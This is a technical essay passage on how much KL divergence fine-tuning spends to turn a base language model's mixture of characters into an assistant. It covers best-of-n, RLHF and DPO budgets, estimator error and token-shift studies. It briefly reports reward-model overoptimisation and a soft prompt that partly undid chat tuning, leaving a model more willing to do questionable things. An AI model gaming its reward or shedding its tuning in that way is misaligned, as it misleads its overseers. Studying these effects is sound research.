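At every position, the base model's next-token distribution is an average of the characters' predictions, weighted by how well each character fits the text so far. When fine-tuning selects one of these characters, the average converges on that character's predictions as the text gets longer, so the per-token KL falls towards zero. But if the fine-tuned model's predictions stay at least 0.05 nats away from every such average, each token adds at least 0.05 nats to the total KL, however much text came before it.

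For instance, suppose all the characters in the base model use a dash for 1% of their tokens, regardless of context, and fine-tuning raises this to 5.5%. This small change adds about 0.05 nats per token to the KL divergence.

| Length of response | Selecting a one-in-a-million character | A new habit at 0.05 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | at most 13.8 nats | 5 nats |
| 500 tokens | at most 13.8 nats | 25 nats |
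| 1,000 tokens | at most 13.8 nats | 50 nats |
| 5,000 tokens | at most 13.8 nats | 250 nats |

At 277 tokens or more, the dashes add more to the KL divergence than the one-in-a-million character does, even if the character is a murderer and the dashes are harmless.

The same habit would add little KL divergence if the base model already contained a character who wrote that way. If an otherwise identical character with a weight of one in a thousand used dashes at a rate of 5.5%, the habit would add at most 6.9 nats, however long the text. Whether a change counts as selection or refinement therefore depends on the pretraining data, and the same fine-tuned behaviour could be selection for one base model and refinement for another.

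Most real fine-tuning presumably does some of both. The inequality from the proof covers this case too. For any fine-tuned model q and any character k,

KL(q ‖ π₀) ≤ log( 1 / w_k ) + KL( q ‖ p_k )

The first term accounts for selecting character k, and the second accounts for changing how that character writes. The bound holds for every k, so it is most useful with the character that makes the sum smallest.

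Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, similarly distinguish persona selection, in which a model settles on a persona for the task, from persona realization, in which it turns that persona into a complete response. They measure shortfalls by task performance rather than in nats. A prompt describing an accountable professional improved results on some of their benchmarks and worsened them on others, which they attribute to shortfalls in both selection and realization.

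### Why the cost of a character is not its difference from another

If the base model is a mixture of characters, KL from the base model measures how improbable a character was in that mixture. It doesn't measure distance from a neutral character, because the base model has no single character. A character can be improbable for reasons that have little to do with its values.

Suppose an irritable forum commenter has a weight of one in twenty in the base model's mixture, and a patient doctor who writes in the English of the 1890s has a weight of one in a million. A model fine-tuned to be the commenter has a KL divergence from the base model of at most 3.0 nats, while the limit for the doctor is 13.8. Someone who ranked the two fine-tuned models by KL would conclude that the doctor had changed more, which is true of the probabilities, but KL doesn't measure which of them would treat a user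 well.

Two characters that are both close to the base model can be far from each other. If a kind and a cruel character each have a weight of one in a thousand, each lies within 6.9 nats of the base model. With the two-word vocabulary from the first section, the kind character might write "sure" 90% of the time at every position, and the cruel one "no" 90% of the time. The KL between them is then 1.76 nats per token in either direction, or 879 nats over 500 tokens, and the total keeps growing with the length of the text.

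Because KL is asymmetric, the two characters can be more than 13.8 nats apart, which would be the limit if KL were a distance and the path between them could go through the base model. The base model gives some probability to everything the kind character writes, so the kind character is close to the base model. But the kind character doesn't give some probability to everything the cruel one writes. If the cruel character uses even one word that the kind one never would, the KL from cruel to kind is infinite.

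*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a mixture of this kind, with a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, where α is the prior weight of the ill-behaved component and β is how distinguishable the two components are. The selection bound depends only on α. Neither α nor β determines the other, so the bound does not measure how different the two characters are.

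The same arithmetic applies when the reference model is an Assistant. If that model were purely the kind character, turning it into the cruel one would produce a KL divergence of 879 nats over 500 tokens. If it still gave the cruel character a weight of one in a million, the divergence would be at most 13.8 nats. These two reference models would be almost impossible to tell apart in everyday use.

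### Whether models behave like mixtures

Calling a model a mixture is a weak claim on its own. If no text is more than 1,000 times as probable under some distribution q as under the base model, then subtracting 0.001·q from the base model leaves 0.999 times another distribution. The base model is therefore a mixture that contains q, whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to q.

The stronger claim, that one fixed weight works for text of any length, can be tested. If a model contains a character, its extra surprise at that character's text, compared with a model that already expects the character, should start high and fade as the text goes on, as in the pirate table. If the extra surprise instead continues at a steady rate, the character needs refinement.

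*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports an experiment close to this test. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, answered the question "What do you think about when you look at the stars at night?" as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then fed each answer back to the model twice, once under the original role prompt and once under a generic helpful-assistant prompt, and recorded the surprise at each token (the negative log of its probability).

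Under the generic prompt, average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high as under the role prompt. The gap then shrank steadily, and the ratio was smaller by token 80. G. speculates that this is Bayesian updating, in which the model initially assigns high probability to the Assistant and shifts it towards the role as evidence accumulates.

The pattern fits a mixture, but the experiment is small, with three roles and one question. The curves show the average surprise over all tokens so far, which includes the high early surprise, so they cannot show whether the extra surprise of later tokens falls to zero or only to a lower level. A running total of the extra surprise would be more informative, because for a mixture it should level off. The first token also has an oddly high surprise of 15 to 22 nats under both prompts. A uniform guess over Llama's vocabulary of about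 128,000 tokens would give only 11.8 nats, and the model wrote these answers itself under the role prompt, so the scoring of that position may differ from the way the text was generated. The model was also post-trained, so the result concerns a mixture that starts out dominated by the Assistant. The same measurement on a base model would bear more directly on how much KL divergence it takes to reach the Assistant.

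Other evidence comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was shown up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and then asked whether it would say various statements. The examples had little effect at first, then the model's answers switched quickly and levelled off. A mixture would produce this S-shape, because evidence adds to the log-odds of a persona, and when the log-odds are far from zero, adding to them barely changes the probability. The fitted formula has a constant for the prior, a term for the evidence and a term for steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98.

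The formula had to be adjusted because later examples added less to the model's log-odds, whereas in an exact mixture each independent example would add the same amount on average. The total evidence grew as the number of examples raised to a power below one. A model that updates more slowly than an exact mixture assigns low probability to the character's text for longer, so selecting a character could require a KL divergence greater than log(1/w). The study also considered only two hypotheses at a time, the persona and its absence, and fitted average behaviour instead of individual answers.

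Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the mixture weights inside the network. They gave the same Llama model up to 128 statements by one of three personas and expressed its internal state as a weighted combination of three vectors, one per persona. The correct persona's weight was one third with no statements and 0.95 after 128, when the other two weights were near zero. They call this evidence qualitative because the true posterior is unknown for real text. They also trained small transformers on synthetic data, for which they could compute the posterior, and found that the mixture weights inside these models tracked it closely.

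The persona experiments described so far all used post-trained models. Kang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. Human replies were about as predictable to the base models as the models' own samples. To the tuned models, human replies were much less predictable than their own, which were very predictable. The base-model result would be expected if base models were mixtures of human speakers, but it would also hold for any model that had learned the overall distribution of human text.

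*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) also gives direct evidence against an exact mixture. It tested the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data does not matter. If such a predictor gives a 30% chance of "yes" for the next item, its forecast for a later item must also be 30% when averaged over the data it would itself generate in between. Language models violated this property, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian uncertainty should. The paper concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

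That rules out an exact mixture for data of this type, but not an approximate one. The order of sentences in a character's writing also usually matters, so the test does not carry over directly. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) say the mixture would be exact if the training data came from a process that first draws a hidden task and then generates a sequence from it, and if the transformer had unlimited data and capacity and perfect optimisation. A real transformer trained on such data only approximates the mixture.

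One of G.'s results also fits the mixture view poorly. The model, playing one of 22 personas, had to judge whether it had written a given text. If the model were a plain mixture of characters, it would weigh every possible writer. For distinctive personas such as the pirate and the dragon, its judgements instead followed how much better the persona predicted the text than the Assistant did, even when someone else had written it. None of 22 substitute personas worked as well as the Assistant as the point of comparison. G. suggests that the model has access only to the persona in its prompt and to the Assistant. If so, it considers far fewer characters than a full mixture would.

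The evidence supports the mixture as a description of how context shifts a model between familiar characters, but it is much too imprecise to justify estimating a character's prior weight to within a few nats from a measured KL.

### Characters without sharp boundaries

One objection is that characters vary continuously, since people can be more or less patient, formal or honest. The weight w of any exact combination of traits would then be zero, which would make log(1/w) infinite.

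Hutter handles this case by replacing the weights with a density over d continuous parameters. Under certain smoothness conditions, the cost is then at most a constant plus a term that grows with the length n of the text:

KL ≤ constant + (d/2) · log( n / 2π )

The KL divergence grows with the length of the text because a longer text determines the parameters more precisely, and a more precise description has a lower prior probability. For ten traits, the growing term is about 25 nats at 1,000 tokens and 37 at 10,000. A habit that adds 0.05 nats per token would add 50 nats at 1,000 tokens and 500 at 10,000. Continuous traits therefore make the difference between selection and refinement less sharp, but they don't remove it. The smoothness conditions hold for simple random processes, but nobody has shown that they hold for language.

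Another, less formal reply is that an assistant doesn't need an exact combination of traits. If any character in some region would do, the original bound applies to the total weight of that region.

### Weights that depend on the context

A character's prior weight also varies with the prompt. The Assistant is an unlikely author for the next line of a pirate novel but a likely one for the line after "Assistant:" in a transcript. The proof still works for each prompt x separately, using the weight w_k(x) that the base model gives the character there, but it no longer gives a single KL figure for the character across all prompts.

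Suppose half of the prompts are chat transcripts, where the Assistant has a weight of one in ten, and half are story openings, where its weight is one in a million. Selecting the Assistant on every prompt gives a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats on the chats and 13.8 on the stories, for an average of at most 8.1. A developer who measured KL on chats alone would report a much smaller number for the same model. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning does make the speaker's personality largely independent of the context.

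Once several replies in a conversation have established a character, the base model assigns high probability to more replies in that character, so they add little KL divergence. A new conversation starts again from the prior over characters. A thousand short replies in separate chats can therefore add up to far more KL divergence than the same thousand replies in a single chat.

### Characters absent from pretraining

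A more serious objection is that training may build a character that the base model never had. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account as roughly true for current models but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. Pretraining data contains no superintelligence, so reinforcement learning would have to extrapolate from the present Assistant. According to the essay, this extrapolation would probably lead to different values from the ones humans would reach, because humans learn their values by a different process.

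One commenter replied that the motives post-training had already strengthened would mostly persist as the model became more capable, since it would never have to guess from scratch what a superintelligence would do. Another pointed out that humans who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Even if both are right, the new character might not be in the base model, since the first commenter claimed only that it would be continuous with a character that was.

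Current models already do some things that the human characters in a base model presumably do not. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, the average surprise of the next token under a model's own predictions. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. Much of this difference comes from comparing chat with web pages. When all the texts were replies to the same twenty prompts, models of about 70 billion parameters had an entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own replies than on those of other models. The base version of Llama showed almost no such difference. In the OLMo-3 family, whose intermediate training stages are public, the effect was absent from the base model, appeared with supervised fine-tuning and grew with later training.

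Very predictable writing can have a refinement cost, because the per-token KL equals the base model's average surprisal on the fine-tuned model's text minus the fine-tuned model's entropy. Wherever the base model is evenly split between two wordings and the fine-tuned model always picks the same one, that choice adds 0.69 nats. Such choices recur throughout a response, but choosing a topic adds to the KL only once. G. and Lindsey found that tuned models asked to "think of a food" kept choosing from a few foods, while base models varied more. If the base model names haggis one time in fifty, always naming it adds 3.9 nats, regardless of the length of the essay about it.

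The base model may also adapt to predictable writing. When G. and Lindsey sampled from it with a bias toward likely tokens, its entropy fell as the text went on, as if it had begun predicting an author who always chose the obvious word. Some of the KL divergence that appears to come from refinement may therefore fade as the text goes on, like the divergence from selection.

Yan and colleagues found something similar for tasks. When the training tasks were varied enough, their small transformers could also handle tasks missing from the training data. They used a separate part of their internal state for these new tasks. Erasing the part that held the known tasks ruined performance on the known tasks but mostly spared the new ones, and erasing the other part did the reverse. If language models do the same with characters, a base model could learn to predict a new character from context without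 having stored it. In theory, this could work for any computable character. Hutter considers a mixture of all computable predictors, in which a character's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it. The KL divergence of a character with a 1,000-bit program from this mixture would be at most 693 nats, even if nobody had ever written like that character. Real networks fall far short of this ideal, by an unknown amount.

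A new character would raise the KL but could not be identified from the total alone. Suppose a model's KL from its base is 16.9 nats on responses of 1,000 tokens. Fine-tuning could have selected a character with a prior weight of one in 22 million. It could also have selected a one-in-a-thousand character, which adds 6.9 nats, and changed that character's writing by 0.01 nats per token, which adds the other 10. Measuring the KL again on responses of 5,000 tokens would help separate these cases, since the total would stay near 16.9 nats in the first case and rise to about 57 in the second.

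## What measured KL budgets show about reaching an assistant

A KL budget is the amount of KL divergence from the reference model that a training run produces or is allowed to produce. Published figures range from a few ten-thousandths of a nat to about 100 nats. Much of this range comes from differences in the reference model and the amount of text covered, not from differences in character.

### Best-of-n sampling

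The easiest budget to calculate belongs to a method that involves no training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its KL from the reference model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

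To derive it, let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that a given response beats. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this for continuously distributed rewards. The KL is the average logarithm of this density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], where E[log u] = −1/n.

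The formula is exact when rewards are continuous, because two samples then never tie. But language models can write the same response twice, and a duplicate gives best-of-n nothing new to choose from. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL. In the paper's example, where a model has two equally likely responses and one is better, the true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats for any n, while the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

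They also bounded the error by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 1,000, the error is at most 0.01 nats if δ is no more than about five in a billion. This is usually true when responses are paragraphs of free text, but not when they are one-word answers.

Best-of-n only selects among responses the reference model wrote, so it cannot introduce new habits of wording, and the KL stays below log n however long the responses are. Suppose a character has a prior weight of one in a thousand and a reward model always scores its writing highest. The best of 1,000 samples would then come from that character 63% of the time. If the reward model did not otherwise distinguish between responses, the KL would be only 3.7 nats.

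The KL depends heavily on the direction in which it is measured. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n on the KL from the reference model to the best-of-n distribution. With continuous rewards, the KL equals this bound, which is 992 nats at n = 1,000, compared with 6 nats in the opposite direction.

### Why reinforcement learning spends more

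The best-known measurements of reward against KL come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studies overoptimisation, in which a language model's score from a reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

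The reference models were GPT-3 models that had already gone through two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Most experiments used one with 1.2 billion parameters. With d for the square root of the KL, the gold scores followed two laws:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. In both laws, the gold score rises and then declines, peaking at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They acknowledge that the law for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, because it implies an infinite slope there.

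Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues attribute this difference to how the two methods search. Doubling n adds about 0.69 nats to the KL of best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the model produced by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

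The Bayesian formula from the second section gives another way to look at the excess. Among all distributions with a given average reward, the one with the smallest KL from the reference model is a reward-tilted reference. For any other distribution q with the same average reward,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π\*) + KL(π\* ‖ π₀)

The first term on the right is the part of the KL that brings no gain in reward. This term is small for best-of-n. If rewards under the reference model followed a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 samples would score 3.24 standard deviations above the average, and no distribution with the same KL could average more than 3.44. The term is larger for reinforcement learning, and some of it could come from new habits of wording that don't affect the reward but add KL at every token.

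Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms have optimised. A change unrelated to the reward can raise the KL without improving any score, and a targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy reward than by KL. Within one method, though, results varied regularly with KL, and the gold scores of a 1.2-billion and a 6-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same KL.

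Despite this warning, people still use KL to compare drift across models. *GOPO* (2026), which introduces a training method based on ranked rewards, describes KL as a drift budget that can be applied fairly to different models. It measures how much KL a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model accumulates in 500 steps, and stops larger models when they reach the same amount. The larger models reached it in about half as many steps. All the models were already instruction-tuned, so the budget covers only changes to an existing assistant.

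### The square-root relation

The square-root relation between reward and KL in the second section comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Bai and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and estimated the KL on responses sampled during training. It was typically below 100 nats. A total of 100 nats would be 0.5 nats per token on a 200-token response and 0.1 on a 1,000-token response.

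The KL penalty had little effect on these figures. Its coefficient was 0.001, so a KL of 100 nats reduced the reward by only 0.1. On Bai and colleagues' reward scale, a difference of 0.1 between two responses means that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one about 52.5% of the time. They suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

They explain the square root by considering small changes. Near the starting model, KL grows with the square of the change, while reward usually grows in direct proportion to the change, and therefore to √KL. In the two-word vocabulary, moving "sure" from 50% to 55% gives a KL of 0.005 nats, and moving it twice as far, to 60%, gives 0.020. Bai and colleagues took the straight line in their plots as a sign that most of the training stayed in this region of small changes.

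They also conjectured that while reward stays proportional to √KL, training might only be concentrating the model on behaviours it already had, and that a departure from the line might mean it was acquiring new skills. However, a straight line doesn't distinguish selection from refinement, because the argument about small changes applies to both. When a model picks up a new habit of wording, KL also grows with the square of the change, so if the reward model scores the habit highly, the plot will show the same straight line.

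Bai and colleagues noted that their curves resembled those of simple rejection sampling, which is similar to best-of-n. The resemblance can't be literal at the upper end of their range, because a KL of 100 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 7 × 10⁴³ responses under the best-of-n formula.

### Direct preference methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths for each method. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

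The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL increased. Runs with larger budgets often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n law, did about as well, so the data do not distinguish between the two laws.

Some of the KL reflected response length. Rafailov and colleagues found that the number of tokens in a response predicted the log-ratio between the trained and reference models much better for the smallest model than for the larger ones. The smallest model also reached much higher KLs at the same penalty strengths. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, too, the larger model had a lower KL after the same number of steps. But *GOPO* found that KL grew faster in larger models, so model size alone evidently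 does not determine the budget.

### Errors in the estimates

Apart from the best-of-n values, these figures are estimates from sampled text. The plain estimate averages the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. A popular alternative, usually called K3, averages r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's. K3 is never negative, and its expected value is the true KL divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that many people prefer it for its lower variance. The two-word example shows when that advantage disappears.

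| Fine-tuned probability of "sure" (base: 50%) | True KL | Log-ratio for "sure" / "no" | K3 for "sure" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.095 / −0.105 | 0.004 / 0.006 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.588 / −1.609 | 0.143 / 2.391 |
| 99.9% | 0.685 | 0.692 / −6.215 | 0.193 / 493 |

For a small change, K3 is close to the true KL on every token, while the log-ratio varies widely. At 90% the two are about equally noisy. At 99.9%, K3 is 0.193 on almost every token, less than a third of the true KL, but about one token in a thousand has a value of 493, which raises the average to the true KL. A sample of a few hundred tokens will probably miss that rare value, so the K3 estimate will be much too low, while the plain log-ratio will be nearly right.

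This is likely with fine-tuned assistants, because they often settle on one of several wordings that the base model used about equally often. Computing the exact KL at each position, as Amini and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

KL figures can also be confusing because some papers sum the KL over a response and others average it over tokens, but both call the result "KL". The sample code in Lambert's lecture sums it. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the sum is 1,000 times the average.

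### Recent open recipes

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL penalty against a reference model as still the most popular way to restrain RLHF training. *DAPO* (2025) omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. Over a 10,000-token response, even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats.

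*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports KL measurements from reinforcement learning on looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. In a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average KL from the reference model rose from 0.013 in the first 20 steps to 0.084 in the last 20. In a run on the harder MATH problems, it reached only 0.003, and the paper describes this as an early sign that the run would bring no improvement. Four other runs with a lower learning rate were still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps.

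The figures are presumably averages per token. A KL of 0.084 nats for a whole response would be a tiny change, hard to reconcile with a successful run, whereas 0.084 nats per token would give about 25 nats over a 300-token solution. Either way, the paper uses KL to check whether training is moving the model at all. The reward concerned only mathematics, so the figure doesn't show how far a model must move from the base model to acquire an assistant's character.

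*Tulu 3* (2024), a fully open recipe for post-training, applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to two versions of a model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after a further stage of DPO. Both could reach the same reward, but with the same penalty coefficient, the version without DPO moved further from its starting point to get there. A larger KL also typically came with lower average scores across benchmarks. On the two mathematics tasks, more KL did not reliably raise even the verifiable rewards.

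A few experiments do measure KL divergence from a real base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gave an agent a fixed KL budget for a whole episode, measured from the base version of Mixtral. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The base model gave silence a low probability at first but predicted it well once it had begun, so the agent used most of its budget at the start. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing but succeeded only some of the time. One would expect this pattern from selection, although a silent speaker is a much simpler character than an assistant.

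| Measurement | Reference model | KL in nats | Text covered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, best of 1,000 | Supervised GPT-3 model | 5.9 | One response of any length | Formula |
| Gao and colleagues, best of 60,000 | Supervised GPT-3 model | 10.0 | One response of any length | Formula |
| Bai and colleagues, RLHF | Model trained to imitate a prompted base model | Typically under 100 | One response | Estimate from samples |
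| *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* | Mixtral base model | 10 or 20 | One episode | Fixed budget |
| *Closing the Loop*, GSM8K | The run's reference model | 0.084 | Probably one token | Average over 20 training steps |

### What a supervised checkpoint leaves out

A KL measured from a supervised checkpoint can omit most of the change from the base model. Suppose the base model gives the Assistant a weight of one in a thousand on chat prompts, supervised fine-tuning raises this to 99%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 99.9%. If the Assistant's text is easy to distinguish from that of the other characters, the KL is 6.8 nats for the supervised stage and 0.007 nats for the reinforcement learning stage. The KL from the base model to the final model is 6.9 nats, but the reinforcement learning log contains only the 0.007.

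The omitted part can also include refinement, since supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the chat format, when to stop, and many preferences about wording. The later log then records only the adjustments to those habits.

The KLs of separate stages do not generally add up to the total KL. In an analysis of repeated rounds of RLHF, Gao and colleagues assume that the square roots of the KLs add up instead, because this matched how KL grew in their runs. Under that assumption, two stages of 25 nats each would leave the model 100 nats from where it started. In the example above, where both stages push towards the same character, the total is close to the sum of the two KLs.

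Bai and colleagues' experiment captures more of the change from base model to assistant than most do. Their reference model had no supervised training on human demonstrations. They fine-tuned a base model to respond as it would after a prompt containing sample conversations, which they describe as much closer to prompting than to ordinary fine-tuning. Their figure of under 100 nats therefore covers roughly the step from a prompted base model to a trained assistant, but not the effect of the prompt.

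### The price in prompt text

The prompt of fourteen sample conversations mentioned in the first section comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) and is about 4,600 words long. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. This is some evidence that the prompt evoked a character with traits the examples didn't show.

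A prompt with just one sample conversation also worked, though the people comparing models found it somewhat worse than the full prompt. Askell and colleagues left completely unprompted models out of this comparison because such models would rarely keep to the dialogue format or mark the end of a reply. Part of a prompt's effect is therefore to establish the format, and a single example seems to do most of that.

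The length of a prompt does not convert directly into nats of KL. At one or two nats per token, a 4,600-word prompt would have a total surprisal of roughly 6,000 to 12,000 nats under a base model, but almost all of that concerns the topics and wording of the conversations. The evidence that a prompt C provides for a character k is log[ p_k(C) / π₀(C) ], which cannot exceed log(1/w_k), where w_k is the character's starting weight in the base model. If the Assistant starts with a weight of one in a thousand, no prompt can provide more than 6.9 nats of evidence for it. The rest of the prompt's information is about other things, such as how long a reply should be.

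Fine-tuning a model on a prompt's text also has a different effect from putting that text in its context. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list predicts similar text but won't necessarily start with 64. To reproduce a prompt's effect without the prompt, they trained a new model to minimise the KL from the prompted model's predictions to its own. This procedure, called context distillation, was also used to make Bai and colleagues' reference model. People preferred the prompted version in about 53% of comparisons.

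*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes using optimised prompts to measure how far a model is from a behaviour. A soft prompt consists of vectors in the model's input, called soft tokens, that need not correspond to any words. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors to produce the target behaviour while the model's weights stay fixed. The conditional distance of a behaviour is the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss on the target data down to a chosen threshold. When no threshold is obvious, Nordby looks for the point where adding tokens stops helping.

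The measure distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. In small Pythia models, four soft tokens were enough to make the model repeat a one-token string almost perfectly. The models' chess move predictions kept improving with hundreds of soft tokens, but they still struggled to produce legal moves.

Nordby also tried to undo chat tuning in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by training soft prompts to make the chat version predict ordinary web text as the original model does. Soft prompts also help a model adapt to the particular dataset, so Nordby trained them for the original model too.

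| Soft tokens | Loss, original model | Loss, chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
| 1 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

With 16 soft tokens, the difference between the two models shrank by about 60%, and adding 48 more shrank it only slightly further. A single token made both models worse. Nordby takes this partial reversal as evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow, meaning that input alone can undo much of its effect.

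However, the loss is averaged over web text, which contains few chats, so it reveals little about how often the model produces dialogue or how it behaves as the assistant. The chat model with a soft prompt was still much more likely than the base model to produce dialogue. It also seemed to have a different character from the ordinary chat model and was far more willing to do questionable things as the assistant. The prompt therefore recovered most of the lost ability to predict web pages without restoring the base model's mixture of speakers.

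Soft tokens are not a unit of KL, because an ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most 10.4 nats of information, while a soft token is a list of continuous numbers and has no such simple limit. Nordby also warns that the results depend on training settings and that limited computing power kept most of the tasks from converging. The chat experiment measures the change from the chat model back to the base model. The change needed to go from the base model to an assistant could be quite different in size.

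### How much an assistant costs

The prompting results suggest that the base models of 2021 already contained something like an assistant, and that a suitable context gave it much of the weight. If so, selecting it in a chat requires at most 6.9 nats, even if its weight is only one in a thousand. That weight is a guess, but it would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude for selection to require 100 nats.

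Training moved that rough assistant by up to about 100 nats per response in Bai and colleagues' runs. I would not attribute most of that to a change in character. Best-of-n can raise the reward considerably with a KL of 6 to 10 nats, and the additional KL from reinforcement learning could reflect changes in wording, length and format. After supervised fine-tuning and long reinforcement learning, a finished assistant may be hundreds of nats from its base model on a long response. None of the budgets above measures that full distance, and we could not tell from the total how much of it was selection.

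Reaching an assistant may also take less KL divergence from newer base models. Since 2022, people have posted large numbers of chatbot conversations online, and some of these presumably end up in pretraining data, which would raise the prior weight of an assistant. If that weight, given a chat prompt, rose from one in a thousand to one in ten, the KL divergence needed to select the assistant would fall by 4.6 nats.

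The effect on refinement could be larger. Once the training data contain many transcripts with an assistant's habits of wording, a base model can recognise the style and predict it, so those habits no longer add much KL at every token. But pretraining had not supplied every feature of an assistant to the base versions of Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3, which lacked the unusual certainty that G. and Lindsey found in tuned models.

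One could test the idea by scoring a single assistant's replies under base models trained before and after chatbot transcripts became common. The base models would have to be otherwise similar, since a better model predicts most text better. If the newer one gave a lower KL, the distance to the assistant would have shrunk without any change in the assistant's behaviour.

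## Which tokens carry the divergence, and how much of it is style

A sequence-level KL of 100 nats could come from a hundred tokens with one nat each or from five tokens with 20 nats each. Since the total is a sum of per-token KLs, one can find the positions that contribute most and read the words there. Many of the large contributions come from openings, connecting words and formatting, so much of a measured KL may have little to do with character. But some words that look like style determine what the model does next.

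### How the base model ranks an assistant's words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) devised a measurement that later studies have copied. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model, Llama-2-7B, the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. A position is unshifted if the base model ranks that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

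On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. Lin and colleagues give a slightly lower shifted share, 5% to 7%, for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and "Remember", which open a reply, connect its parts or introduce a closing reminder. Words that carried knowledge were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice.

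"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" concludes that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the language style of an assistant, and reports that a prompt with three restyled examples achieves much of the same effect. But "style" loosely describes the tokens that shift most, which also include "cannot" and "sorry". If a model writes "cannot" where the base model would have started giving instructions, it has refused a request, and what an assistant refuses is surely part of its character.

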